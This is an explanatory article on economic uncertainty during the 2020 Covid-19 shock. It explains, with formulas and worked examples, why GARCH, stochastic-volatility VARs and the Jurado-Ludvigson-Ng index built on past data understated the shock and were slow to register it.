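# Why Models Built on Past Data Mismeasure Economic Uncertainty in Sudden Shocks

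## What economic uncertainty is and what happened to it in early 2020

Economic uncertainty is how wide a range of outcomes the economy could reach, given what people know today. When the future becomes harder to predict, firms put off hiring and investment, households save more, and lenders charge more for credit. *The cost of not knowing* (Andersson, Bobasu and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank article, estimates that surges in uncertainty reduced euro area growth by about 0.4 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026.

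Nobody can observe uncertainty directly, so economists estimate it. Some fit a statistical model to decades of data and use its past errors to judge how large its next error is likely to be. Others infer what people now expect from option prices, newspaper articles and survey answers. When Covid-19 struck, the economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and Stephen Terry argued in *COVID-Induced Economic Uncertainty* (2020) that models of past data were a poor guide to how uncertain the future had become.

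### The collapse of spring 2020

The US unemployment rate was 3.5 percent in February 2020, its lowest in over 60 years. In April it was 14.7 percent, the highest in 80 years. Altig, Baker and colleagues (2020) write in *Economic uncertainty before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* that the official rate was probably too low, because the survey counted many people on temporary layoff as employed but absent from work. Including them raises the April rate to 19.5 percent. Early in the year, between 200,000 and 280,000 Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits each week. Over the next twelve weeks 40 million did, an average of about 3.3 million a week.

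US payrolls fell by 20.7 million jobs in April 2020, about ten times the previous record for a single month. That record was a loss of roughly 2 million in September 1945, at the end of the Second World War, according to *COVID-19 related job losses continue to mount* (2020), a note from the property-services firm JLL. The combined loss for March and April was 22.4 million jobs, or 15 percent, according to Ansell and Mullins's *COVID-19 ends longest employment recovery and expansion in CES history* (2021), an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employment had fallen by an average of 3 percent in the four previous downturns, and by 6 percent in the worst of them, in 2007–09. In April, 244 of the 257 private industries in the bureau's count lost jobs.

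Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, fell at an annual rate of 17.4 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, according to *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). An annual rate is the fall that would result if the same pace lasted a whole year; the actual fall over the two quarters was about 9.1 percent. Altig and colleagues, writing in the summer of 2020, gave a figure of 11.2 percent. The 17.4 percent figure remains the official one because the annual update that BEA (2026) scheduled for September 2026 goes back only to the first quarter of 2021 for most statistics.

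By one measure, the economic shock of early 2020 was far outside past experience. Serena Ng, an econometrician at Columbia University, uses a monthly index that summarizes the common movement of more than a hundred economic series, especially those for output and jobs. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19* (Ng, 2021) reports that the raw index would have been 19 standard deviations from its average in March 2020, compared with four in the 2008 financial crisis.

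Earlier pandemics offered little help either. Altig and colleagues compare excess mortality, the deaths above the normal number, as a share of the US population. It was 0.067 percent in the 1957–58 influenza pandemic, 0.050 percent in the 1968 one, and 0.054 percent for Covid-19 by 10 July 2020. But the 1957–58 pandemic affected the economy only mildly, and in 1968 output and employment grew at a healthy pace. The Spanish flu a century earlier was about ten times as deadly, but it struck a very different society. Based on these precedents, even a forecaster who knew the early Covid-19 death toll in advance would have had little reason to expect what happened to the economy.

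### Uncertainty as the expected size of the forecast error

The definition that most of the technical literature uses comes down to a forecast and how far it is likely to miss. Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2013), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, write it for a single economic series, such as GDP growth or employment:

$$U_{jt}(h)=\sqrt{E\left[\left(y_{j,t+h}-E[y_{j,t+h}\mid I_t]\right)^2 \mid I_t\right]}$$

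Here $y_{j,t+h}$ is the value that series $j$ will take $h$ periods from now, and $I_t$ is the information that people have today, at time $t$. The symbol $E$ stands for an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the inner term, $E[y_{j,t+h}\mid I_t]$, is the best forecast anyone can make today. The forecast error is the outcome minus this forecast. The formula squares the error so that misses in either direction count, averages the squares over the possible outcomes, and takes the square root. Uncertainty is therefore the typical size of the forecast error to expect, given what is known now. For the economy as a whole, Jurado and colleagues average this quantity over many series.

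Suppose next year's growth will be either 1 or 3 percent, with equal chances. The best forecast is 2 percent, which will miss by one percentage point either way, so uncertainty is one point. Then news changes the two possibilities to 0 and 4 percent, again with equal chances. The best forecast is still 2 percent, but it will now miss by two points, so uncertainty has doubled.

The same toy economy shows that uncertainty differs from a bad average outlook. If growth will be either −3 or −1 percent, the forecast is −2 percent, yet uncertainty is back at one percentage point. Uncertainty also differs from confidence, which, as Andersson and colleagues explain, concerns the most likely outcome, not the width of the range around it. In the spring of 2020 the outlook worsened and the range widened at the same time, which makes the two easy to confuse.

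Realized volatility is how much a series actually moved over some past period. In the example, uncertainty doubles on the day the news arrives, but realized volatility doesn't change because past growth is the same as it was the day before. Volatility can also overstate uncertainty. A toy shop whose sales triple every December has very volatile sales but may face hardly any uncertainty about them. Jurado and colleagues stress that one has to remove everything forecastable from a series before the remaining variation can be used to measure uncertainty.

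Forecasters may also agree with one another while all being unsure. If ten of them publish 2 percent in the second version of the example, their disagreement is zero but uncertainty is two points. If instead five are certain of 1 percent and five are certain of 3 percent, they disagree even though none of them is unsure. Altig and colleagues still regard wide disagreement about GDP growth as a reasonable proxy for high uncertainty. Andersson and colleagues are more cautious because disagreement and uncertainty can differ in these ways.

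In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities or can reasonably estimate them, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A roulette player faces risk. Someone asked in March 2020 how long a lockdown of a modern economy would last, or whether a vaccine would work, faced something closer to uncertainty. The formula above cannot cover Knight's uncertainty, because without probabilities there is no average to take. Economists' measures of uncertainty therefore mostly capture what Knight called risk, since they all depend on someone assigning probabilities to future outcomes. Andersson and colleagues use "uncertainty" more broadly, to cover three conditions that were all present in early 2020: a wide range of possible outcomes, odds that are hard to quantify, and an economy whose underlying structure seems to be changing.

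### Backward-looking and forward-looking

Baker and colleagues classify measures of uncertainty by the information they use. Forward-looking measures reflect, at least in part, what people anticipate, while backward-looking measures come from historical data. The forecast horizon doesn't affect the classification. If an economist uses fifty years of statistics to estimate how uncertain growth will be over the next twelve months, the estimate is backward-looking. A company's answer to a survey question about its sales over the same twelve months is forward-looking, because the manager who answers can take account of a lockdown that began yesterday.

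The line between forward-looking and backward-looking measures is not sharp. Baker and colleagues count both the VIX, an index of the price swings that options traders expect, and the realized volatility of share prices as forward-looking. Realized volatility records past price swings, but share prices move when expectations change, so last week's swings carry some information about what investors feared last week. Conversely, the large model of Jurado and colleagues includes stock and bond prices among its inputs. It is backward-looking mainly because it turns its inputs into an estimate based on how such data were related to later forecast errors over the previous decades.

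A common model of this kind is the vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts several economic series at once, each from its own past values and those of the others. Next month's industrial production might equal a constant, plus some fraction of this month's production, minus some multiple of this month's interest rate, plus a surprise. The economist estimates the fraction and the multiple, called weights, by finding the values that would have fitted past data best. Altig and colleagues fit a VAR to five monthly series (a measure of uncertainty, share prices, the interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers, manufacturing employment and industrial production). They use three months of history for each, so every equation has fifteen weights and a constant.

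Besides a single predicted number, a VAR can produce a density forecast, which gives a probability for every outcome. A forecast of "1 or 3 percent, with equal chances" is a very crude example. In the simplest case, an economist centers the distribution on the VAR's prediction and sets its width by the size of the model's past forecast errors. That width is the model's estimate of uncertainty. If the past data contain no shock remotely like that of April 2020, the forecast gives such a shock almost no probability.

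### The claim of April 2020

Every measure of uncertainty that Altig and colleagues examined rose, but by very different amounts. Between January and mid-March 2020 the VIX rose by about 500 percent, while the model-based index of Jurado and colleagues rose by 35 percent. The scales differ, so the percentages alone do not prove that the model mismeasured uncertainty. The index did reach its highest value ever in March, but this was only slightly above its 2008 peak, even though Ng's activity index moved nearly five times as far from its average that month as it had in the financial crisis.

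Baker and colleagues were writing on 4 April, before most of these figures existed. They argued that the outlook had changed too suddenly for methods based on historical data to give suitable measures of uncertainty. They granted that such methods capture recurring patterns, such as many series becoming more volatile in recessions, but judged them "less useful in the wake of abrupt shifts and once-in-a-century ...". They applied this criticism both to the index of Jurado and colleagues and to GARCH, a model that estimates the next period's variance from recent surprises. Altig and colleagues, among them Baker, Bloom and Davis, restated the argument that summer. The argument rests on three premises.

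A model-based measure of uncertainty assumes that the statistical relationships of earlier decades, and the meaning economists attach to them, still hold during a sudden and novel event. The evidence from spring 2020 shows that the event had no close precedent, but we cannot tell from the job losses alone whether those relationships broke or stayed the same under an enormous shock.

Baker and colleagues say many important data series arrive about 90 days late, though a table in the same paper gives a delay of 60 days for the models, as does *Covid-induced Economic Uncertainty* (2020), their short memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank. Even the quickest official statistics lagged behind events. The employment report of 3 April missed more than ten million newly lost jobs. The April figures came on 8 May, when *Statement of William W. Beach* (Beach, 2020), by the commissioner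 of labor statistics, reported a loss of 20.5 million jobs, a little below the later count. Surveys of forecasters can be out of date too. The latest round of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that Baker and colleagues class as forward-looking, dated from 14 February and was just as useless in early April.

Policymakers need to know how uncertain people feel now, because firms and households act on the uncertainty they perceive. Altig and colleagues therefore want measures of perceived uncertainty for both forecasting and policy. Jurado and colleagues instead set out to measure how predictable the economy objectively is, whatever people believe. Even a perfect model of that kind would not measure how uncertain people feel. Perceptions can also be mistaken, since people can fear the wrong things or be calm when they should not be.

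Faster data would address the complaint about delay but would not fix a broken relationship, and a repaired model would still not measure what managers believe. The critics themselves still used models built on past data. To estimate the damage, Baker and colleagues fed the fall in share prices and the rise in the VIX up to 31 March into a VAR that links output to natural disasters, coups, revolutions and terrorist attacks in 38 countries between 1987 and 2017. Their measure of uncertainty was therefore current, but its estimated effect on output came from past disasters. They estimated that the US economy would be 11 percent smaller in the last quarter of 2020 than a year before, with a 90 percent confidence interval that extended to a contraction of nearly 20 percent, and attributed about half of the loss to uncertainty. In BEA's figures, the contraction ended in the second quarter and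 growth followed.

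## How statistical models estimate uncertainty from past data

GARCH and the index of Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng, the two methods that Baker and colleagues criticized, both estimate the size of the next forecast error from past ones. These errors come in clusters. Large moves in prices or output tend to follow large moves, and small moves tend to follow small ones. The crudest estimate, the average size of all past errors, would ignore this clustering and be the same every month. GARCH, stochastic volatility and the index use the clustering in different ways to let the estimate change over time.

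### GARCH

Until the 1980s, people who wanted to track changing volatility mostly used a rolling standard deviation, computed for instance from the last 22 trading days. The econometrician Robert Engle, in *GARCH 101*, points out that this gives every day in the window the same weight and every earlier day no weight at all. In 1982 he proposed a model called ARCH, which lets the data determine the weights. His research assistant Tim Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added the previous variance to the equation, which produced GARCH:

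$$h_{t+1}=c+a\,e_t^2+b\,h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's variance for period $t$, $e_t$ is the surprise in that period (the outcome minus the forecast), and $c$, $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. An economist estimates the constants by finding the values that make the past surprises most probable. After that, each update needs only the latest surprise and the latest variance.

The weight $a$ sets how strongly the latest surprise affects the estimate, and $b$ sets how much of the previous estimate carries over. Because the previous estimate includes earlier surprises, $b$ also keeps them in the current estimate, with a weight that shrinks gradually and never quite reaches zero. The constant $c$ keeps the variance from falling to zero. If $a+b$ is below one, the variance tends toward a long-run average, $V=c/(1-a-b)$.

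Engle gives the example of a trader who knows that daily share price moves have a long-run standard deviation of 1 percent. Yesterday the trader forecast 2 percent for today, and today's surprise was 3 percent. With weights typical of daily data (0.02 on the long-run variance, 0.9 on the last forecast and 0.08 on the new surprise), the forecast for tomorrow is $\sqrt{0.02\times1+0.9\times4+0.08\times9}$, or 2.08 percent. The forecast rises by only 0.08 percentage points, even though the surprise was 50 percent larger than the forecast.

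The sum $a+b$ governs how long a jump lasts. The expected squared surprise tomorrow is tomorrow's variance, so the variance to expect the day after is $c+(a+b)h_{t+1}$. Repeating the step $k$ times gives

$$E_t[h_{t+1+k}]-V=(a+b)^k\,(h_{t+1}-V)$$

A fraction $a+b$ of any excess variance over the long-run average therefore remains after each day. Engle fitted the model to ten years of daily returns, up to March 2000, on a mixed portfolio of American shares and bonds. He found $a=0.0772$ and $b=0.9046$, which add up to 0.9818. Suppose the variance is at its long-run average and a surprise four times the usual size arrives. The next variance is then 2.16 times the average, so the typical expected move is about 47 percent larger. Half of the excess variance remains after 38 trading days, and only about 1 percent after a year. If the sum were 0.9, half of the excess would be gone in about seven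 days.

The GARCH forecast for a sufficiently distant date is therefore always the long-run average, whatever happened today. With Engle's numbers, a year ahead is distant enough.

Squaring the surprise also discards its direction. This matters for share prices because falls tend to bring more volatility than rises of the same size, and economists have built variants of GARCH that allow for the difference. Bollerslev (2023), in *The story of GARCH*, lists dozens of acronyms for GARCH variants and notes that the simple equation above has been surprisingly hard to beat at forecasting new data. Although GARCH had its great success in finance, Bollerslev first applied it to uncertainty about US inflation, using quarterly data from 1948 to 1983.

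### Stochastic volatility in a VAR

In a GARCH model the variance can rise only after a large surprise has arrived. Stochastic volatility models give the variance a random movement of its own. Giorgio Primiceri (2004), in *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy*, built such a model into a VAR for US inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. Leaving aside the links between the equations, the surprise in each of them is

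$$e_t=\sigma_t\,\varepsilon_t,\qquad \log\sigma_t=\log\sigma_{t-1}+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim N(0,W)$$

The term $\varepsilon_t$ is a random draw with a standard deviation of one, and $\sigma_t$ scales it. The logarithm of $\sigma_t$ follows a random walk, so each quarter's value is the last quarter's plus a random step, $\eta_t$. Working in logarithms keeps $\sigma_t$ positive and makes the steps proportional, so a step of 0.1 raises $\sigma_t$ by roughly 10 percent from any starting point.

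The size of the steps, $W$, limits how fast volatility can move. Suppose the typical step is 0.1 per quarter. Over ten years, the steps can easily accumulate to leave volatility nearly twice as high or half as high as it began. But doubling within a single quarter would take a step seven times the typical size, which is practically impossible under the model.

Economists cannot observe $\sigma_t$, so they infer it from the surprises. A very large surprise may mean that volatility has risen, or that volatility is unchanged and the draw was a rare one. With a small $W$, a big rise in volatility is itself improbable, so the model attributes most of the surprise to a rare draw. The value of $W$ is estimated from the same history. Primiceri started from a guess of about 1 percent per quarter, but gave it only the weight of four observations, against nearly four decades of quarterly data. Lenza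 and Primiceri (2020) explain in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* that if volatility has never changed by more than a factor of two or three from one month to the next, a model fitted to that history will have trouble capturing a much bigger jump. This limitation, which they say also applies to GARCH models, became important in 2020.

Unlike GARCH, a random walk has no average to return to, so taken literally it would eventually carry volatility past any limit. Primiceri accepts this because the model covers a finite period and the assumption directs attention to lasting shifts. Chan (2023), in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, reviews versions in which volatility does drift back toward an average. In one of them, a single factor scales the variances of all series up and down together. This is restrictive, but in a study of 14 major US series, one common component explained about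 66 percent of the variation in their volatilities. Similarly, Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, find that a few factors account for most of the drift in a VAR's coefficients and variances, and that these factors move closely with measures of macroeconomic uncertainty.

In the most widely used version, the estimate of uncertainty can depend on the order in which the economist lists the variables, even though that order has no economic meaning. Primiceri found that the order made little difference in his three-variable model. However, Chan cites a later test on four variables in which reordering them left the point forecasts essentially the same but substantially changed the density forecasts.

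### The index of Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng

A model with only three variables has little information about an economy, so it makes errors that a better-informed forecaster would avoid. Jurado and colleagues therefore begin with 279 monthly series from 1960 to 2011, 132 of them mostly macroeconomic (output, jobs, prices, housing, orders) and 147 financial. They condense these into 12 factors, each a weighted combination of all the series. Together, the factors account for about 54 percent of the variation in the data. The first factor mostly follows share returns, and the second follows production and employment.

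For each of the 132 macroeconomic series, they forecast next month's value from the series' last four values and whichever factors help to predict it, adding some squared terms to capture nonlinear relationships. They subtract the forecast from the outcome to get the unforecastable part. They then fit a stochastic volatility model to these errors, in which log variance drifts back toward an average. For every month, the model estimates how large the next error in that series is likely to be.

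To look further ahead they have to project the variance forward, because errors accumulate. Take a series that simply carries over a fraction $\phi$ of its value each month. The error in a two-month forecast is then $\phi$ times next month's surprise plus the surprise of the month after, and its variance is

$$U_t(2)^2=\phi^2\,E_t[\sigma_{t+1}^2]+E_t[\sigma_{t+2}^2]$$

The full model must also forecast the factors, and the possible errors in those forecasts add to the uncertainty of every forecast more than one month ahead. Uncertainty about a series can therefore rise because the stock market or industrial activity has become harder to predict, even if nothing has changed in the series itself.

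The last step is to take the square root for each series and average the results across all 132 with equal weights, for horizons of one, three and twelve months. The average excludes the 147 financial series because they are so volatile that they would dominate it, making it little more than an index of financial volatility. *Downside and Upside Economic Uncertainty* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Board economists Londono and Ma, still computes the index in much this way, with more than 200 predictors. It notes that, by construction, the index counts a good surprise as much as a bad one.

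### Why the forecastable part comes out first

The toy shop's December sales are volatile but easy to foresee, and a recession can be partly foreseeable too. If a country's industrial production normally grows by 0.2 percent a month and then falls by 1 percent a month for half a year, someone who always forecasts the normal rate will miss by 1.2 points every month and conclude that production has become very uncertain. But after the first month or two, falling orders and job losses make another decline easy to foresee. A forecaster who uses them might predict a fall of 0.9 percent and miss by 0.1 points.

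Jurado and colleagues tested how much it matters to remove the forecastable part of a series by estimating uncertainty twice, once with their full set of predictors and once with a constant average as the forecast. They show results for eight important series, including industrial production, manufacturing jobs, housing starts and inflation. For all eight, estimated uncertainty during the 2007–09 recession was lower with the full set of predictors, and the gap was especially large for production, employment and two interest rate spreads. Even for the stock market, which many people consider unpredictable, using the predictors lowered estimated uncertainty in every episode, and sharply in 2007–09. Their argument against using stock market volatility as a stand-in for uncertainty rests partly on this result.

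The correction depends on the quality of the forecasts. If the model omits a predictor that people use, its forecast errors will be too large and some of the measured uncertainty will be spurious. Using hundreds of data series is meant to reduce this problem.

### The record before 2020

Between July 1960 and December 2011, the one-month index was at or near a high level, defined as 1.65 standard deviations above its mean, in only 49 of 618 months. These months all fall around the recessions of 1973–74, 1981–82 and 2007–09, the last of which was the most extreme. At horizons of three and twelve months, the index exceeds this threshold only in the last two recessions. The series with the highest uncertainty differed each time, consistent with the history: commodity and materials prices in the mid-1970s, short-term interest rates in the early 1980s, and bank reserves in 2007–09.

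Nicholas Bloom, one of the four economists behind the April 2020 critique, had earlier used jumps in stock market volatility to identify 17 episodes of high uncertainty. His count is not quite comparable with the three episodes in the index of Jurado and colleagues, because he measured jumps against a moving trend. By his rule their index shows five episodes, adding 1990 and 2001, which is still far fewer than 17. On 19 October 1987 share prices had their largest one-day percentage fall on record and stock market volatility soared, but their index barely moved. Jurado and colleagues find it hard to believe that the economy was as uncertain that month, in a year without a recession, as in the financial crisis.

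The index also moves much more slowly than stock market volatility. Half of the effect of an unexpected rise in volatility fades within four months, compared with 53 months for the index. Unexpected rises in the index are associated with deep and lasting falls in production and employment. They account for up to 29 percent of the error in forecasting production, against about 7 percent for stock market volatility. These results don't establish whether uncertainty causes recessions or results from them.

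Other models give a similar history. In Primiceri's VAR, shocks to interest rates were far more volatile between 1979 and 1983, when the Federal Reserve was targeting the money supply, than before or since, and shocks to inflation and unemployment became smaller in the later part of his sample. Chan describes the same pattern across many US series, with high volatility in the 1970s, a sharp decline from the early 1980s and a new surge in 2007–09. In *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Andreas Dibiasi and Samad Sarferaz (2021) used quite different data, treating the first published figure for GDP growth as a forecast and its later revisions as the error, for 39 countries. For the United States, uncertainty was highest in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the early 2000s and the financial crisis. These methods broadly agree on the main episodes, which is good evidence that they measure something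 real about the postwar economy, although all these episodes built up over months or years.

### Scoring the estimates against outcomes

All these models define uncertainty as the expected size of the forecast error, which can be checked against outcomes. Engle did this with a hypothetical portfolio of $1 million. On 23 March 2000, just before the technology share slump, his GARCH model implied that the portfolio should lose more than about $40,000 on only one day in a hundred. He kept the estimated constants fixed and updated the threshold daily for the next year and a quarter. Losses exceeded it once, compared with about three times expected for a perfect threshold, so the model was slightly too cautious. However, the model had an advantage because volatility was already rising before the test began, and its volatility forecast for the first day was almost double the ten-year average.

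Scoring a forecast also requires a good measure of the outcome. In the 1990s, skeptics compared GARCH forecasts with squared daily returns and found that the forecasts explained almost none of the variation. But a daily return is a very noisy measure of that day's volatility, since a price can swing wildly and close where it opened. Bollerslev recalls that he and Torben Andersen responded in 1998 by adding up the squared returns within each day, which measures realized volatility much better. The forecasts then explained as much as half of the variation.

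GDP and employment have no minute-by-minute prices, and each forecast can be compared with only one outcome. Economists can still measure how much probability a density forecast assigned to the actual outcome, then average this over many forecasts. On such tests, according to Chan's review, VARs with stochastic volatility fit the data better and forecast better than VARs with constant variance. The long history makes these tests possible, but a typical quarterly sample contains only a handful of recessions.

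Estimates for past dates also use later data. Primiceri's estimate of volatility in 1975 uses data up to 2001, which he considers appropriate for studying history but not for judging forecasts. Jurado and colleagues re-estimated their equations each month using only the data up to that date, and the resulting index had a correlation of 0.98 with the original. This result also partly addresses Dibiasi and Sarferaz's warning that a model with fixed coefficients may mistake a change in the economy's structure for a change in volatility.

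It doesn't settle their other objection, that the data are the final, revised figures, which nobody had at the time. Jurado and colleagues chose these figures deliberately. They argue that people know their own incomes, prices and orders long before a statistical agency publishes the totals, so using only the figures published at the time would understate what people knew. They add that share and bond prices respond to news at once. Dibiasi and Sarferaz build their measure from the figures available at the time, but they count a GDP figure as final only after three years, so their figures for the most recent quarters have had fewer revisions.

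## Why the estimates fail when a shock is sudden and new

No measure of uncertainty predicted the collapse of spring 2020. Even the VIX, which reflects options traders' expectations, was only about 15 in January, so this failure was not unique to models built on past data. A fairer test is how quickly and fully a measure registers a shock once people know about it. By early April people knew about this one. In a survey of British firms that Altig and colleagues use, the share naming Covid-19 as their largest source of uncertainty rose from about 25 percent to almost 90 percent in less than four weeks. Models fitted to past data do badly on this test for several reasons, most of which can be shown with a few lines of arithmetic on a GARCH model.

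### One large shock in a GARCH model

In this example, the surprises in a monthly series are measured in standard deviations of a normal month, so a typical surprise has a size of about 1. The constant is 0.02, the weight on the last squared surprise is 0.10 and the weight on the last variance is 0.88. The two weights add up to 0.98, close to the sum that Engle found for daily returns. The long-run variance is $0.02/(1-0.98)=1$, as it should be in these units.

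Before the shock the variance is at its long-run level, so the model's forecast standard deviation is 1. Then a surprise of 20 arrives. If surprises follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the chance of one this large is less than one in $10^{88}$. The variance for the following month is

$$h=0.02+0.10\times20^2+0.88\times1=40.9$$

and its square root, the new forecast standard deviation, is about 6.4. To look further ahead, recall that a fraction 0.98 of the excess variance remains after each month. The twelfth month after the shock is eleven steps beyond the first, so its expected variance is

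$$1+0.98^{11}\times(40.9-1)\approx 32.9$$

which gives a forecast standard deviation of about 5.7.

This forecast understates uncertainty at the outbreak and overstates it afterwards. The model gives 1 for a month that brings a shock of 20. It gives 6.4 for the next month, which is less than a third of the right figure if that month's shocks are as large. If the economy is back to normal within a year, the right figure for the twelfth month is 1, and the model's forecast is nearly six times that.

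The overstatement shrinks during calm months because the model updates its variance every month. If every surprise after the shock has a size of exactly 1, the excess variance shrinks by 12 percent a month instead of 2 percent, and the estimate falls to about 3.3 by the twelfth month. That is still more than three times the true figure.

### The estimate cannot rise before the surprise is in the data

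GARCH and stochastic volatility models have no term for news. If a government announces on the 16th of the month that it will close schools and restaurants, an economist using either model has to wait until the resulting surprises appear in the data.

These models catch up with a shock sooner when the data are frequent. Baker and colleagues partly acknowledge this, accepting that realized volatility over a short window reacts quickly to abrupt changes. If daily surprises suddenly became five times as large as normal and stayed that way, Engle's equation, with his constants for daily returns, would put the standard deviation at about 3.6 times normal after ten updates and about 4.2 times after twenty. Ten updates take two weeks with share prices but ten months with monthly employment figures.

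In financial markets, a model built on past data can respond quickly to a sudden shock. The volatility estimate from a GARCH model fitted to daily returns would have climbed steeply during March 2020. Estimates of uncertainty about output and jobs can't respond this way because no daily record of surprises exists for them. Share prices are a poor substitute because the stock market can be in turmoil when the rest of the economy is not, as Jurado and colleagues found for October 1987.

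### How far it can rise depends on earlier shocks

In the GARCH equation, a large enough surprise can push the variance to any level. But with a weight of 0.10 on the latest surprise, a very large surprise raises the standard deviation to only about $\sqrt{0.10}$, or 32 percent, of the surprise's size. In the example, raising the forecast to 20 in one step would take a surprise of about 63. A larger weight would let the estimate jump further, but it would also make the estimate jump after every moderately bad month. The fitted weight is small because it comes from decades in which moderately bad months were common and extremely bad ones were absent.

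Stochastic volatility models have a similar limit, because the typical size of their random steps also comes from past data. Lenza and Primiceri estimated how far the jump of 2020 went beyond the two- or threefold changes that such models can handle. Their monthly VAR covers US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. The main part of the fix they propose is to let the standard deviation of all shocks rise by an unknown common factor in each pandemic month. The most probable factors are about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May.

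For comparison, suppose surprises of exactly these sizes hit the GARCH example:

| Month of 2020 | Size of the surprise | GARCH forecast for that month |
|---|---|---|
| March | 17 | 1 |
| April | 70 | 5.5 |
| May | 20 | 22.7 |

The forecast is 17 times too low in March and about 13 times too low in April. In May it is close, but only because the economy happened to calm to the level the model had reached. The forecast for June is 22.2, and the forecast for May 2021, made with data for May 2020, is still about 20.

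Some models built on past data did show a very large rise in uncertainty. *Measuring Uncertainty and Its Effects in the COVID-19 Era* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) fits a VAR to 30 monthly series, 18 macroeconomic and 12 financial, and defines macroeconomic uncertainty as the part of volatility that the macroeconomic series share. This estimate, which has a historical average of about 1, rose to nearly 5 in May 2020 and fell to about 2 in June. It is the best evidence that a statistical model need not miss the scale of such an event.

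This result comes with two qualifications. First, the model allows each series a temporary outlier of up to 20 times its normal standard deviation, a feature Carriero and colleagues added because of the pandemic. For employment in April, the estimated outlier was about 18. The model's total standard deviation for employment rose by about 4 in logarithms, a factor of roughly 55 (the paper describes it as 400 percent), and much of this came from the outlier. Second, the estimates are very imprecise. The band that should contain the true value with 70 percent probability had an average width of 0.2 from 1960 to 2019, and even in October 2008 it was only 0.8 wide. In May 2020 it was 4.6 wide, nearly as large as the estimate itself. Carriero and colleagues used data up to June 2020, from a September release, and expected later data to change the estimates. Their result shows that a model can capture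 the scale of the shock some months later, but a policymaker in April 2020 could not have had this estimate.

### Official data arrive late

Most macroeconomic models need figures that arrive 60 to 90 days late, and even the quicker employment report showed only the beginning of the collapse. According to Lenza and Primiceri, unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points in March, about seven times its typical monthly change. In the GARCH example, a surprise of 7 raises the next month's forecast from 1 to only 2.4, but in April unemployment rose by 10 percentage points, about a hundred times the typical change.

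An index built from many such series is slower still, because someone has to collect them all and run the model again. The paper that Altig and colleagues revised in late August 2020 tracks the VIX up to 4 August, but its series for the index of Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng ends in April. The index is still delayed today. In the St. Louis Fed's public database, the December 2025 value of Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng's *JLN 3-Month Ahead Macroeconomic Uncertainty* dates from an update of 9 March 2026, 68 days after the month ended. Updates typically come twice a year, according to *Uncertainty Data*, the web page that distributes the index, so the values for some months take much longer to appear.

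Publication delays don't fully explain the failure. Economists now use faster data to estimate the current state of the economy, and the index already includes 147 financial series that are available immediately. But these series would not have signaled anything unprecedented. Ng computed the first financial factor, which mostly follows share returns, without any adjustment for Covid-19. At the outbreak it was −4.71, almost the same as the −4.73 of October 2008 and less extreme than the −6.15 of October 1987. Over the same weeks, the main factor for output and jobs was moving toward 19 standard deviations from its mean. In the fast data, spring 2020 looked like a repeat of the financial crisis until the slower data on output and jobs arrived.

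### Afterwards the estimate stays too high

Volatility declines slowly in the GARCH example because the weights add up to nearly 1. The standard stochastic volatility model has a stronger version of this problem. Its volatility follows a random walk, so its best guess of next year's volatility is this month's. The same four economists point out in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) that the model therefore treats every change in forecast uncertainty as permanent. Once it has attributed part of the April 2020 shock to higher volatility, it projects that volatility forward indefinitely. It gave wider forecast ranges than models that allow one-off spikes. The economists considered the narrower ranges more reasonable, but called this a subjective judgment.

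Whether the estimates were too high depends on how uncertain the economy still was, and there is a serious case that uncertainty remained high. Altig and colleagues report that firms' uncertainty about their own sales was still extreme in late June 2020, when stock market volatility had already fallen far. Ng finds that economic uncertainty was high at the end of the year, even after she removed the part connected with the virus and although output and jobs had largely rebounded. The assumption that volatility changes slowly is also reasonable, since in the second paper by Carriero and colleagues the standard model fits US data from 1985 to 2007 better than the models with outliers do.

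However, a model whose estimate stays high for the wrong reason doesn't help in deciding when uncertainty has fallen. In the GARCH example, the rate of decline is 2 percent a month because most earlier episodes of volatility built up and faded over many months. After March 2020 the decline depended on lockdowns, vaccines and government support, which past volatility data contain no information about. Lenza and Primiceri faced the same difficulty. With data only up to May 2020, they had to assume a rate of decline, and chose 20 percent a month. If the typical shock is 20 times normal in May 2020, their assumption makes it about three times normal in March 2021, while the GARCH example would still have it near 20. Nobody could tell from the data available in June 2020 which was closer.

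### The extreme months distort the other estimates

A model of past data estimates volatility and how strongly each series depends on its earlier values, and a few extreme months can change the second set of estimates too. The usual method, least squares, chooses the estimates that minimize the sum of the squared errors, so one error 70 times the normal size counts as much as 4,900 normal ones. If the errors in the three pandemic months of Lenza and Primiceri's 378-month sample were 17, 70 and 20 times the usual size, those months would account for about 94 percent of the sum.

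A toy series shows what can happen. Suppose that it normally moves by about 1 a month and that it carries over 0.3 of each month's movement into the next. Least squares estimates the carry-over by multiplying each month's value by the next month's, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared values. For 360 ordinary months this gives $108/360=0.3$. Then, after a month without any movement, the series falls by 17 in March and by 70 in April. The estimate becomes

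$$\frac{108+17\times70}{360+17^2}=\frac{1298}{649}=2$$

One pair of months has raised the estimated carry-over from 0.3, at which disturbances fade quickly, to 2, at which they double every month. Economists call such behavior explosive. If the series falls by another 20 in May, the estimate drops to 0.49. Both changes would have happened within two months, with the data for the other 360 months unchanged.

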